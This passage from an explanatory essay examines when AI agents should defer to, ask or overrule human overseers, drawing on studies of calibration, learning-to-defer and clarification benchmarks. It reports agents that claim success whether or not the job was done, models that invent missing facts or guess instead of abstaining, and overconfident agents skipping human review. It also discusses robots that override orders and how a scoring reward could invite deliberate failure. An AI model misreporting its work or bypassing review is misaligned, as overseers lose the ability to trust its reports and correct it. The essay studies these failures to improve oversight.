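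The system still ranked the women by risk as well as before, but the relation between its score and the actual risk had shifted, so the old cutoff was now in the wrong place. After about two weeks, the researchers chose a new cutoff from the recent data. Recalls fell to 6.7% and 10%, still well above the human rate of 4.7% at both services. Kelly and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, but they found large swings from week to week. With only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, it is hard to tell a real change from chance.

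Their system read mammograms without deferring to anyone. A deferral rule relies on the same sort of cutoff, but it also depends on a human, whose behavior can change too. Eisemann and colleagues expect radiologists to behave differently as they get used to the software. A radiologist who learns to trust the "normal" label may look less carefully at those exams, and her past records would then overstate her current accuracy.

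One reply is that people make similar mistakes. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, so that the rule also suits new people. This should work for errors caused by a difficult case, such as a melanoma without pigment, and less well for errors caused by gaps in one person's knowledge. The overseer who can't interpret the accounting files, for example, may have a colleague who can because they set that system up. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) addresses this by training a system to adapt to a new person from a small sample of their decisions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies the related problem of learning continuously while the available experts change.

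### Outcomes that nobody records

A system needs new records to keep learning, but its records are incomplete if it defers only some cases. Once the agent in the folder example decides all the accounting files itself, it gets no further evidence of how well the overseer would handle them. If she learns the old system and her accuracy rises from 55% to 90%, the agent will still decide those cases itself, with 65% accuracy.

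The agent can avoid this by occasionally handing over a case that it would normally keep. Suppose it does so with 20 accounting folders chosen at random from 1,000. If the overseer hasn't improved, each one adds 0.15 to the expected loss, so the experiment adds as much loss as three mistakes. If she has improved, she will get about 18 right instead of 11, which is hard to explain by luck. Handing over the rest would then reduce the expected loss by 0.2 per folder, the equivalent of nearly 200 mistakes in total. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm asks its mentor in randomly chosen rounds for a similar reason. The experiment is less attractive when actions are irreversible, because some of the human's mistakes would be permanent too.

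Random handovers don't help if nobody finds out which decision was right. In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected 1,156. Some of the women whose alerts were rejected may have had cancers that the software had spotted, but this will only become clear after two to three years of follow-up. The CoDoC study used 39 months of follow-up in its British data to reduce this problem, and MASAI counted cancers diagnosed between screenings for the same purpose. Waiting for outcomes makes the records more complete but also older, which worsens the problem of change over time.

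For an agent tidying a drive, the record of past errors may never be complete. The owner of a wrongly deleted folder will probably complain, but nobody notices when a folder is wrongly kept. An overseer who keeps everything will therefore have almost no recorded errors, and a system trained on that record will learn to hand her far too many folders.

### Language models that learn to ask

Radiologists' archives contain a human decision for every image, but there is no comparable archive for clarification, because nobody knows how a user would have answered a question the agent didn't ask. Developers who want to train a language model to ask clarifying questions therefore usually have another language model play the user.

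Ordinary preference training scores each reply by itself. This favours a complete answer to a vague request over a question, because the benefit of a question appears only later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates how the conversation might continue after each candidate reply and scores the whole conversation. The score combines the quality of the final result, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. The researchers used these scores to train a small Llama model, both by preference tuning (showing it better and worse replies) and by reinforcement learning.

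Across document writing, coding and mathematics, the trained models did 18.5% better on the tasks than the comparison models, and 46.3% better on interactivity. The interactivity gain is less impressive than it looks, because interactivity was part of the reward. In a more informative study with 201 people, users' satisfaction rose by 17.6% and they spent 10.4% less time.

The researchers also tested whether the habit carried over to a new task, answering questions about short passages, where some of the questions were ambiguous. The trained model asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. If one question in ten is ambiguous, the training would add about 37 useful requests and about 160 needless ones per 1,000 questions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a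 wrong answer is than a needless request.

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), by Sun and colleagues, includes the user's burden in the reward more directly. Its agents worked on software engineering and research tasks with simulated users who had different preferences about communication. The reward increased when the agent completed the task and respected those preferences, and decreased when it asked questions that were hard for the user to answer. Averaged over measures of task completion, respect for preferences and burden on the user, the trained agents scored 21.6 points higher than GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model. They also adapted to preferences that had not come up in training.

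The weights in such a reward determine how many questions the agent asks. Suppose the agent gets 1 for completing a task and loses 0.05 for each question. If asking would raise the chance of success from 97% to 99%, it would add only 0.02 to the expected reward, so training will teach the agent not to ask. That is right for a restaurant booking. On a task where failure is a hundred times as bad, the same question would add 2, but the agent has already learned not to ask. The weights can also make an agent ask too much, which may be why the agent trained to ask in REVOIR's household tests asked so many more questions than REVOIR did.

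A developer could vary the stakes during training and state them in each task, so that the model learns to take them into account. The LHAW experiments, in which Claude asked more selectively when the user was a busy executive, suggest that language models can respond to such descriptions. The training would still depend on the simulated user behaving like a real one. If it always replies at once with the missing fact, questions will seem more useful than they are.

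## Can the agent's own confidence be trusted?

The calculations for acting, thinking and asking all start from the agent's belief. Dong and colleagues, for example, get this belief by prompting a language model for its probabilities. If the probabilities are wrong, an agent can calculate correctly and still choose badly.

In the deletion example, a correct deletion gains 10, a mistaken one loses 100, checking the logs subtracts 0.5 and asking subtracts 1. Suppose that nine out of ten such folders are unneeded, but the agent puts the probability at 0.995 instead of 0.9. It estimates the value of deleting at once as 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 100 = 9.45. It estimates the value of checking the logs, and asking if they don't settle the matter, as 9.95 − 0.9 = 9.05. So it deletes the folder without checking or asking. At the true rate, deleting at once is worth −1, while checking the logs and asking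 if necessary is worth 8.1.

Now suppose the agent's belief is 0.9 but nobody needs 99.5% of such folders. The agent checks and asks needlessly.

| Agent's belief | True rate | What the agent does | Average result | Best available | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.9 | Deletes at once | −1 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | Checks, then asks if necessary | 9.05 | 9.45 | 0.4 |

Overconfidence here causes about 23 times as much loss as underconfidence. If an agent reports 0.995 confidence but there is more than about a 4% chance that the true figure is 0.9, it should still check and ask. The gap between the two losses comes from how much a mistake loses. If a backup reduces that amount to 5, deleting at once is best whether the true figure is 0.9 or 0.995, so misjudging it does no harm.

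The more overconfident an agent is, the less it also values asking a question that could reveal its mistake. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. It values a perfect answer at 100 × (1 − p), where p is the probability it assigns to nobody needing the folder. If p is 0.995, that value is 0.5. But somebody actually needs one folder in ten, so an answer would raise the average result from −1 to 9, a gain of 10. The agent has undervalued the question by a factor of 20.

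An overconfident agent also has less chance to discover its error, because it gets no feedback unless somebody notices that a folder is missing and complains. An underconfident agent keeps getting the overseer's answers, and after a few hundred folders it could notice that it is nearly always right.

### The option that looks best is probably overrated

An agent's estimates can be right on average and still mislead it, because it chooses the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate is likely to be too high. The result therefore tends to be worse than the agent expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

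The online explainer *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example in which three options are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 and is as likely to be too low as too high. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85.

Overrating its own plans can stop an agent from asking. Suppose that asking the overseer is worth 0.5 after its cost, and that every plan the agent could carry out alone is worth 0, so the agent should always ask. If it considers one plan, and its estimate has the same random error as before, it will overrate the plan enough to act alone about 31% of the time. It asks less often as it considers more plans, acting alone 67% of the time with three plans and more than 97% with ten.

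The same effect can make an agent ask too often when it chooses between questions. Dong and colleagues' method picks the question with the highest estimated value. That estimate is probably too high, which may have contributed to the method's losses when questions carried a large penalty.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards what such options are usually worth. If the true values of the options vary around 0 as widely as the errors do, the agent should halve every estimate. With three options, the option that looks best has an estimated value of about 1.2 before the adjustment and 0.6 after it, which matches its true value on average. But the agent has to know how large its errors usually are. An overconfident agent underestimates its errors, so it will adjust too little.

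### When the agent's model of the human is wrong

An agent can also be confident because it has never considered the right explanation. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows when this makes an agent worse than one that simply follows orders.

Milli and colleagues model a human who gives a robot an order at each step. The robot doesn't know her preferences, but it can infer them from her orders so far and then do what it estimates she would like best, even if that isn't what she ordered. They prove that if the robot's model of her is correct, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and strictly better if she sometimes makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgment, though it also learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence of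 her preferences.

This result changes when the robot's model leaves out features the human cares about. In the simulations, the human chose among ten actions and cared about ten features of each. A robot that didn't know about some of those features obeyed less often than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than it would have with the correct model, but in the long run it still gained as much as possible.

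The assistant that thinks Alice cares only about price and comfort has this problem. If she orders a hotel that is more expensive and less comfortable than the one next door, no weighting of price and comfort explains her order, so the assistant books the one next door. If its model also includes how a hotel treats its staff, it can explain her order and follow it. Including something she doesn't care about, such as the color of the lobby, does little harm, because the assistant will learn from her later orders that its weight is close to zero.

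Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, which was ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose what was ordered. A robot with the right features can nearly always explain a single order this way. If it often can't, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

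That test depends on a particular way of estimating preferences from a fixed list of features, and a language model has no such list to test. Milli and colleagues' broader advice still seems sound. They conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should lean towards obedience while their models of people are poor. As the off-switch game showed, an agent's uncertainty makes it defer by the right amount only if that uncertainty is accurate. Here the agent has the wrong model, so its uncertainty is inaccurate, and more data may only make it surer of that model.

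### Coding agents that expect to succeed

Most of the evidence on today's agents is about whether they can predict their own success, which is a simpler question. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software projects. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, when it could read the code but not run it, and again after seeing the finished change (the "patch"). In a further version, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving its estimate.

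| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Errors of this size would change what an agent should do. Suppose a correct patch gains 10, a faulty one loses 10, and a human review that catches every fault subtracts 3. An agent that gives its patches a 73% chance of being correct expects to gain 7.3 − 2.7 = 4.6 by releasing one without review and 7.3 − 3 = 4.3 by having it reviewed, so it skips the review. If only 35% of the patches are correct, releasing them unreviewed loses an average of 3 per patch, whereas reviewing them would have gained 0.5.

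An overconfident agent could still be useful if it were more confident about its successes than about its failures. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random estimates score 50%. The three models scored 58%, 51% and 55% after seeing the patch. They scored higher before the attempt, at 62%, 53% and 64%, although they had less information. With 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but it appeared in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that after a model sees a plausible-looking patch, its estimate reflects the task's difficulty less.

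Asking the models partway through a task to estimate their chance of success didn't help much either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimates fell slightly more on the tasks Claude went on to solve than on those it failed, so a larger drop was not a sign that it would fail.

A rule such as "ask a human if confidence is below 70%" would have missed most of the failures. After an ordinary review, the models gave 72% of their failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct. When the models looked for bugs first, that share fell to 45%.

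These models are about a year old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks and found that, before starting, all of them overestimated their success rate by 13 to 41 percentage points. The gap was two or three points wider on the harder of two sets of tasks, because the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates did. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that halfway through long tasks, agents reported 77% confidence on average and succeeded 31% of the time. Their confidence didn't predict failure well until shortly before the end, when asking a human would save little.

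Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed those that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model put its chance of success at 62% on average, but it settled only nine of the 87, or 10%.

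Settling nine open conjectures is remarkable, and the gap partly reflects how the model chose its problems. It picked those with high estimates, so it also picked problems whose difficulty it had underestimated, another case of the optimizer's curse. Kaddour and colleagues drew their tasks at random, so selection doesn't explain their gaps. The mathematical estimates were also somewhat useful for ranking, with an AUROC of 71%. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70.

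One likely cause of overconfidence is the feedback agents get. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to operate a company's business software. It almost always reported success, whether or not it had done the job properly. A badly formed command produced an error message, but a command that broke company policy ran normally. The paper suggests that training on code has taught such agents to treat a task as complete once the program runs.

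### Confidence that rises with every reply

An agent that asks questions has to judge after each answer whether it knows enough to stop. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using guessing games and quiz questions that revealed one clue at a time. After each clue, the model guessed the answer, and the researchers measured its confidence in several ways.

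When the models stated their confidence as a number, it typically differed from their accuracy by 40 percentage points or more. The researchers also measured confidence by the probability that a model gave to the word "true" when judging its own guess. They replaced some clues with an empty exchange, the question "Is this a valid hint?" and the answer "Yes". In a city-guessing game, the smaller Llama model's confidence rose from 74% to 85% after the empty exchange, but only to 83% after a real clue. An agent like this would stop asking too soon, because even an empty reply makes it more confident.

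Zhang and colleagues got better results by asking the model whether the clues were sufficient to rule out every other answer, rather than whether its guess was right. For the larger Llama model in the city game, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 80 points to 5. After an empty exchange, its confidence fell from 14% to 3%. The method was less reliable on other models. The larger Qwen model became less confident after a real clue as well as after an empty exchange.

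### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Many users never see a confidence figure, so it matters whether a model says when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and declined answers.

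The leading models differ greatly on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which it replaced, but guesses more often.

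How much this matters depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The firm's score adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. The last column below shows the approximate score if a wrong answer subtracted 10 instead, as for deletions, where a mistake does ten times as much harm as a correct deletion does good.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer loses 1 | Score if it loses 10 |
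|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 48 | −108 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 54 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 46 | 27 |

The counts for Claude follow from its score and hallucination rate. Claude gives the most correct answers of the three, but it would be the worst choice where errors have serious consequences. Argon scores lowest in the ordinary version and highest in the other version.

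A model can also get a low rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly, so a low rate doesn't prove good calibration. But the differences show that a capable model doesn't have to guess often. They presumably reflect how each company trains its models and what it rewards.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

One remedy is to make accurate confidence part of the training reward. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model to state, at every step of a task, its probability of eventually succeeding. The reward for a stated confidence c was

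reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the agent gets the highest reward on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

On its own, this rule could lead an agent to fail on purpose to improve its score. An agent that is certain to fail and says so scores 1, while an agent that accurately reports an even chance scores only 0.75 on average. Hathidara's training also rewards success. If success adds 1, an agent that accurately reports its chance p of succeeding scores 1 + p² on average, so its average score always rises with its chance of success.

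In simulated household tasks, the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success fell from 42 percentage points to less than 12 after training, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing successful from failing attempts at the same task. Its confidence would therefore help it decide whether to take on a task alone, but not notice a mistake during the task, such as renaming the wrong folder.

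The training also needs tasks whose outcomes a program can check. It would be hard to collect enough examples of whether an overseer wanted a folder deleted.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A simpler remedy is to correct the agent's reported confidence without changing the agent. If past records show that an agent was right 90% of the time when it reported 99.5%, a program can replace 0.995 with 0.9 before doing the calculation. In the deletion example, this recovers the whole loss of 9.1. *Platt scaling* makes this correction by fitting a smooth curve from stated confidence to the actual success rate, ideally using records not used in training.

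Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex gave after seeing the patch. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to 1, but the AUROC stayed at 58% because Platt scaling preserves the order of the estimates. Most patches would get a corrected estimate close to 35%. Such estimates are accurate on average and stop the agent from releasing its work unreviewed, but they hardly help a human decide which patches to review.

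A correction also holds only for the kind of work in the records. The breast-screening system had this problem when its cutoff no longer fitted after seven years, and an agent's tasks may change from one day to the next.

### Second opinions

Another way to measure confidence is to run the model several times and calculate the share of matching answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this was usually the most accurate measure on quiz questions with a single definite answer. For the smaller Llama model on one set of these questions, the average gap was 11 points, compared with 51 for stated confidence. In the city game, the gap was still 57 points for the larger Llama model and 69 for the larger Qwen model. If a model guesses the same wrong city every time, this method rates it as fully confident.

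Different models can also make the same mistake. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict success or failure before coding tasks. All three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs first, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

Looking for bugs can reveal real faults. In one case, an ordinary review gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still drop the new information, and the patch did fail. For Claude and Gemini, bug-hunting lowered confidence more on faulty patches than on good ones, though the difference could be due to chance. For GPT, it lowered confidence equally on both, so it didn't help the model tell them apart. Bug-hunting also raised the price of a review from $0.23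 to $0.52.

Having a different company's model do the review didn't reliably help. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, every combination of models was overconfident. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, which suggests that it favored its own work, but Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%.

A separate assessor can also learn from past results instead of reading the agent's work. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts whether a coding agent will succeed from the model it uses, the software around the model and the features of the task. The predictions are informative even on tasks the assessor hasn't seen. This kind of assessor isn't biased toward the agent's plan, and a plausible patch can't sway its prediction because it doesn't read the patch. However, the paper's method uses each task's tests and correct solution, which are available in a benchmark but usually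 not for a new job.

### Approaches that do not use stated confidence

Under most of the more cautious views from earlier sections, unreliable confidence still causes problems, but different ones. With KnowNo, poor calibration leads to extra questions instead of extra mistakes, which is safer. But if an agent's estimates barely distinguish success from failure, as with the coding agents, a cutoff strict enough to stop most of the failures will also stop most of the successes, and the agent will ask about nearly everything.

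Plaut and colleagues' agent relies on its measure of similarity instead of its confidence, but a poor measure can make it just as wrong about what is familiar. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent must assign the true model of the world a reasonable probability from the start. Milli and colleagues' robot fails a similar requirement when its model leaves out something the human cares about.

Learning to defer relies on how often the agent has been right instead of on its stated confidence. This is an improvement where the records are good, as in breast screening, but an overconfident agent tidying a drive has few such records to learn from.

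Fixed rules come closest to avoiding this problem. If software outside the model enforces them, the agent's confidence has no effect on whether it asks a human. People decide instead which actions need approval. They can also be wrong, but they can take their time, and others can check their work before the agent acts.

An agent can follow a fixed rule and still use its own estimates. When Wang and colleagues gave their policy wrong estimates, the average cost rose by less than 1%, largely because their agents never acted on a guess. A bad estimate could lead to a wasted search or question, but not to a mistaken purchase. The deletion example works the same way if a rule requires the agent to confirm, from the logs or with the overseer, that nobody needs a folder before deleting it. The overconfident agent then chooses only between checking the logs first, worth 8.1, and asking straight away,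 worth 8. Even if it also misjudged the logs and asked straight away, it would lose 0.1 instead of 9.1.

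## Can more thinking replace asking?

Even perfectly calibrated confidence isn't enough for an agent to decide whether to think longer or ask. An agent that is 50% sure a calculation is right should redo it, but one that is 50% sure a new user wants a window seat should ask, because thinking harder won't help.

### What thinking can settle and what only the human knows

An agent can remove some uncertainty by thinking or searching. It can read a website's code to work out whether a patch will repair the site, and it may find a manager's delivery limit in the records of earlier orders. Only the human can supply other facts, because she has never stated them or because they have changed since the records were last updated. For example, she may prefer one of two similar hotels, or a driver may have to leave early today.

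In many cases, an agent has to investigate before it can tell what to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), includes a task in which an agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a database. The agent has to explore the database to discover that nothing in it defines "quick". More exploration is then useless, and the agent should ask how many seconds the user has in mind. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps in such database tasks when it could explore, but only 11% when it could read just the task description.

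*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) separates questions that nobody could answer as worded, such as "When did the war end?", from well-posed questions that a particular model will get wrong. A single confidence figure covers both, so the agent can't use it to choose a remedy.

Suppose an agent has to write a quarterly report and thinks its user is equally likely to mean fiscal or calendar quarters. The right report is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Searching the company's files subtracts 0.2 and asking the user subtracts 1.

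| Plan | If the files settle it | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 5 | 5 |
| Search, then guess if necessary | 9.8 | 4.8 |
| Search, then ask if necessary | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Ask straight away | 9 | 9 |

Searching first and then asking is better than asking straight away if the files have more than a 20% chance of settling the question. An agent that misjudges this chance loses at most 0.8, but one that guesses after a fruitless search loses about 4. So the agent doesn't need to know in advance which sort of uncertainty it faces, as long as it recognises when a search or a line of thought has produced nothing useful.

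### Planning with facts that only a person knows

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark built around facts that agents cannot find by themselves. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and scheduling machines. The agent gets a short request, the organisation's records and a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a fully stated problem. The overseer knows several other facts about the current day. The agent can ask about these before it submits a plan, but the overseer sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about specific people or objects, such as vehicles.

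A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best possible one, up to a maximum of 1. The solver also calculates how much each hidden fact matters. For a fact h, this *regret* is

regret(h) = min over plans x of max{ loss of x without h, loss of x with h }

The agent has to commit to one plan without knowing whether the fact holds. The regret is how much the safest plan loses, in the worse of the two cases, compared with the best plan for that case. It is zero if the same plan is best in both cases.

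In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to keep the total distance short. In the records, vehicle 1 must return to the depot by 11:40, but today's deadline is 10:00. A plan that uses the time until 11:40 has a loss of 1 if the deadline is 10:00. A plan that gets the vehicle back by 10:00 works in both cases, but if the deadline is 11:40, it is 35.3% longer than necessary, a loss of 0.353. This is the safest plan, so its loss is the regret of not knowing the new deadline.

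Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline today, 10:40. The same plan is best with or without this deadline, so its regret is zero, even though it sounds just as important. Tang and colleagues added facts like this to most tasks to test whether agents ask only about what matters or about everything.

The regret of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's deadline has a regret of only 0.007 if the agent already knows all the other hidden facts. The opposite is true of a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride, which has a regret of zero by itself and 0.141 once the agent knows the rest. A fact can also make the outcome much worse without being worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend.

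Regret resembles the value of information, but it is based on the worst case and doesn't account for probabilities. A deadline that almost never changes can have high regret, even though asking about it every morning may not be worthwhile.

Tang and colleagues tested four models, with a simulated overseer whose replies they had fitted to those of real people:

| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when told everything | Facts that mattered, learned | Look-alikes, learned |
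|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5–28% of their plans were impossible to carry out. They could usually make a workable plan from the facts, but they failed to find out many of the facts they needed when some were missing. The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the facts that only looked relevant, so their questions were only slightly more selective than indiscriminate ones. Even that small difference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of those that only looked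 relevant.

An agent can't be expected to learn all of one group and none of the other, because the solver calculates regret from the true facts, which the agent doesn't have. But the agent could use its own solver to test which deadlines would change the plan if they moved, then ask about those first. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions roughly this way. More thinking would then help by improving the questions.

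The rule against general questions makes the tasks harder than some real ones. A dispatcher who heard "is anything different today?" would probably mention the early return, and one such question might replace ten specific ones. The models also ran each task only once, and three of them are "Flash" models, which are usually lighter and cheaper versions. These are reasons to doubt the size of the gap more than its existence.

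### Waiting for the human to correct the plan

An agent could skip the questions, submit a plan and wait for the overseer to point out what is wrong. In Ask2Decide, letting the models revise a rejected plan up to twice reduced the share of impossible plans from 58–98% to 42–58%. GLM-5.3 Flash improved considerably even though it hardly asked anything, because it could infer from a rejection that something was wrong.

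Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the overseer in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it. Participants often said only that the plan wouldn't work. A language model playing the overseer with ordinary instructions omitted the fact in 7% of its replies. Tests with simulated users can therefore make learning from a correction look easier than it is.

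The agent in these sessions still usually recovered. Its final plan was impossible in 7.6% of sessions with people and 6.1% with the ordinary simulated overseer. But the participants could see an automatic check of each plan, and no plan took effect until they accepted it. If the agent had sent the drivers out with its first plan each time, about a third of those plans would have failed.

### Reasoning instead of looking

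Long reasoning can help a great deal when a problem contains all the information needed to solve it, as when a model settled nine open conjectures in geometry, but agents often face problems that lack some of this information.

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 4,018 attempts by agents to fix software bugs and found three ways they reasoned instead of acting. Some agents kept planning and made little progress. Others issued several commands at once, each assuming that the one before had worked. Others stopped based on a predicted result, without running the code to check it. A language model scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for this behaviour. Higher scores were associated with lower success, and models trained to reason at length scored nearly three times as high as other models.

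This doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the failures, since a hard bug could cause both. OpenAI's o1 also did better with more reasoning, fixing 29.1% of the bugs at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low effort. But the high setting cost $1,400 and the low one $400. Running the low setting twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3% for $800. Those models are now outdated, but the trade-off remains. An agent that can run a test in a few seconds has little reason to spend minutes predicting its result.

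Longer reasoning can even lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) demonstrates this on specially built tasks, although the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports a similar problem with factual questions. Thinking longer is unlikely to give a model a fact it never learned, but it may lead the model to accept a plausible guess.

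### Does reasoning make models less willing to say they can't answer?

An agent that recognises that it is missing a fact has to say so. Researchers call this *abstention*, which includes saying "I don't know" and asking for the missing information.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. One question was how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. To isolate the effect of reasoning, the study compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science. With more room to think, they answered answerable questions more accurately, but their abstention stayed the same or fell. They often expressed doubt or invented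 the missing number in their reasoning, then gave a definite answer. The results for o1 were mixed.

All of those models are obsolete, but studies from autumn 2026 found much the same effect in newer ones. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked 27 models about features added to the video game *Minecraft* too recently for the models to know about them. Thirteen of the models can run with thinking on or off. When they had no access to documents, turning thinking on made eight of the 13 significantly less likely to say that they lacked the answer, by 14 percentage points on average, and made none more likely to.

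Many of the lost admissions became denials that the thing in question existed. When Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, was asked how many armour points copper horse armour gives, it replied that the item didn't exist and would give 0. The right answer is 4. Counting such denials as abstentions changes the finding about thinking. But they are harmful in an agent, because it may go on to act as if the item didn't exist.

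In the same study, a single search of an older set of documents made nearly every model more likely to admit ignorance, presumably because the results didn't contain the answer. When Thakur and colleagues let the models request up to two more rounds of search, admissions of ignorance fell significantly in 30 of 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving more material on the same topic seems to have made the models more likely to answer questions that none of it answered.

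*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) suggests why this happens. Reasoning models of 4 to 32 billion parameters abstained less reliably than both ordinary versions of the same models and 83 people. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but then kept reasoning and answered anyway. People, in contrast, spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

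Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward that penalised any reasoning after the model had established whether something was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models still answered ordinary questions well. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that training aimed at unanswerable questions made a model with 3 billion parameters competitive with much larger ones.

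The cause therefore seems to be what developers reward. If training gives credit only for correct final answers, a model gets no reward for stopping when it detects missing information. There is less evidence on the largest commercial models, but their rates of guessing on the Artificial Analysis test range from 4% to 59%, and that variation is consistent with this explanation.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

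Programming tasks are convenient for studying clarification because researchers can remove details from the description of a task with a known solution and see whether the agent asks for them. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reported that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, although interacting with the user improved their results by up to 74%.

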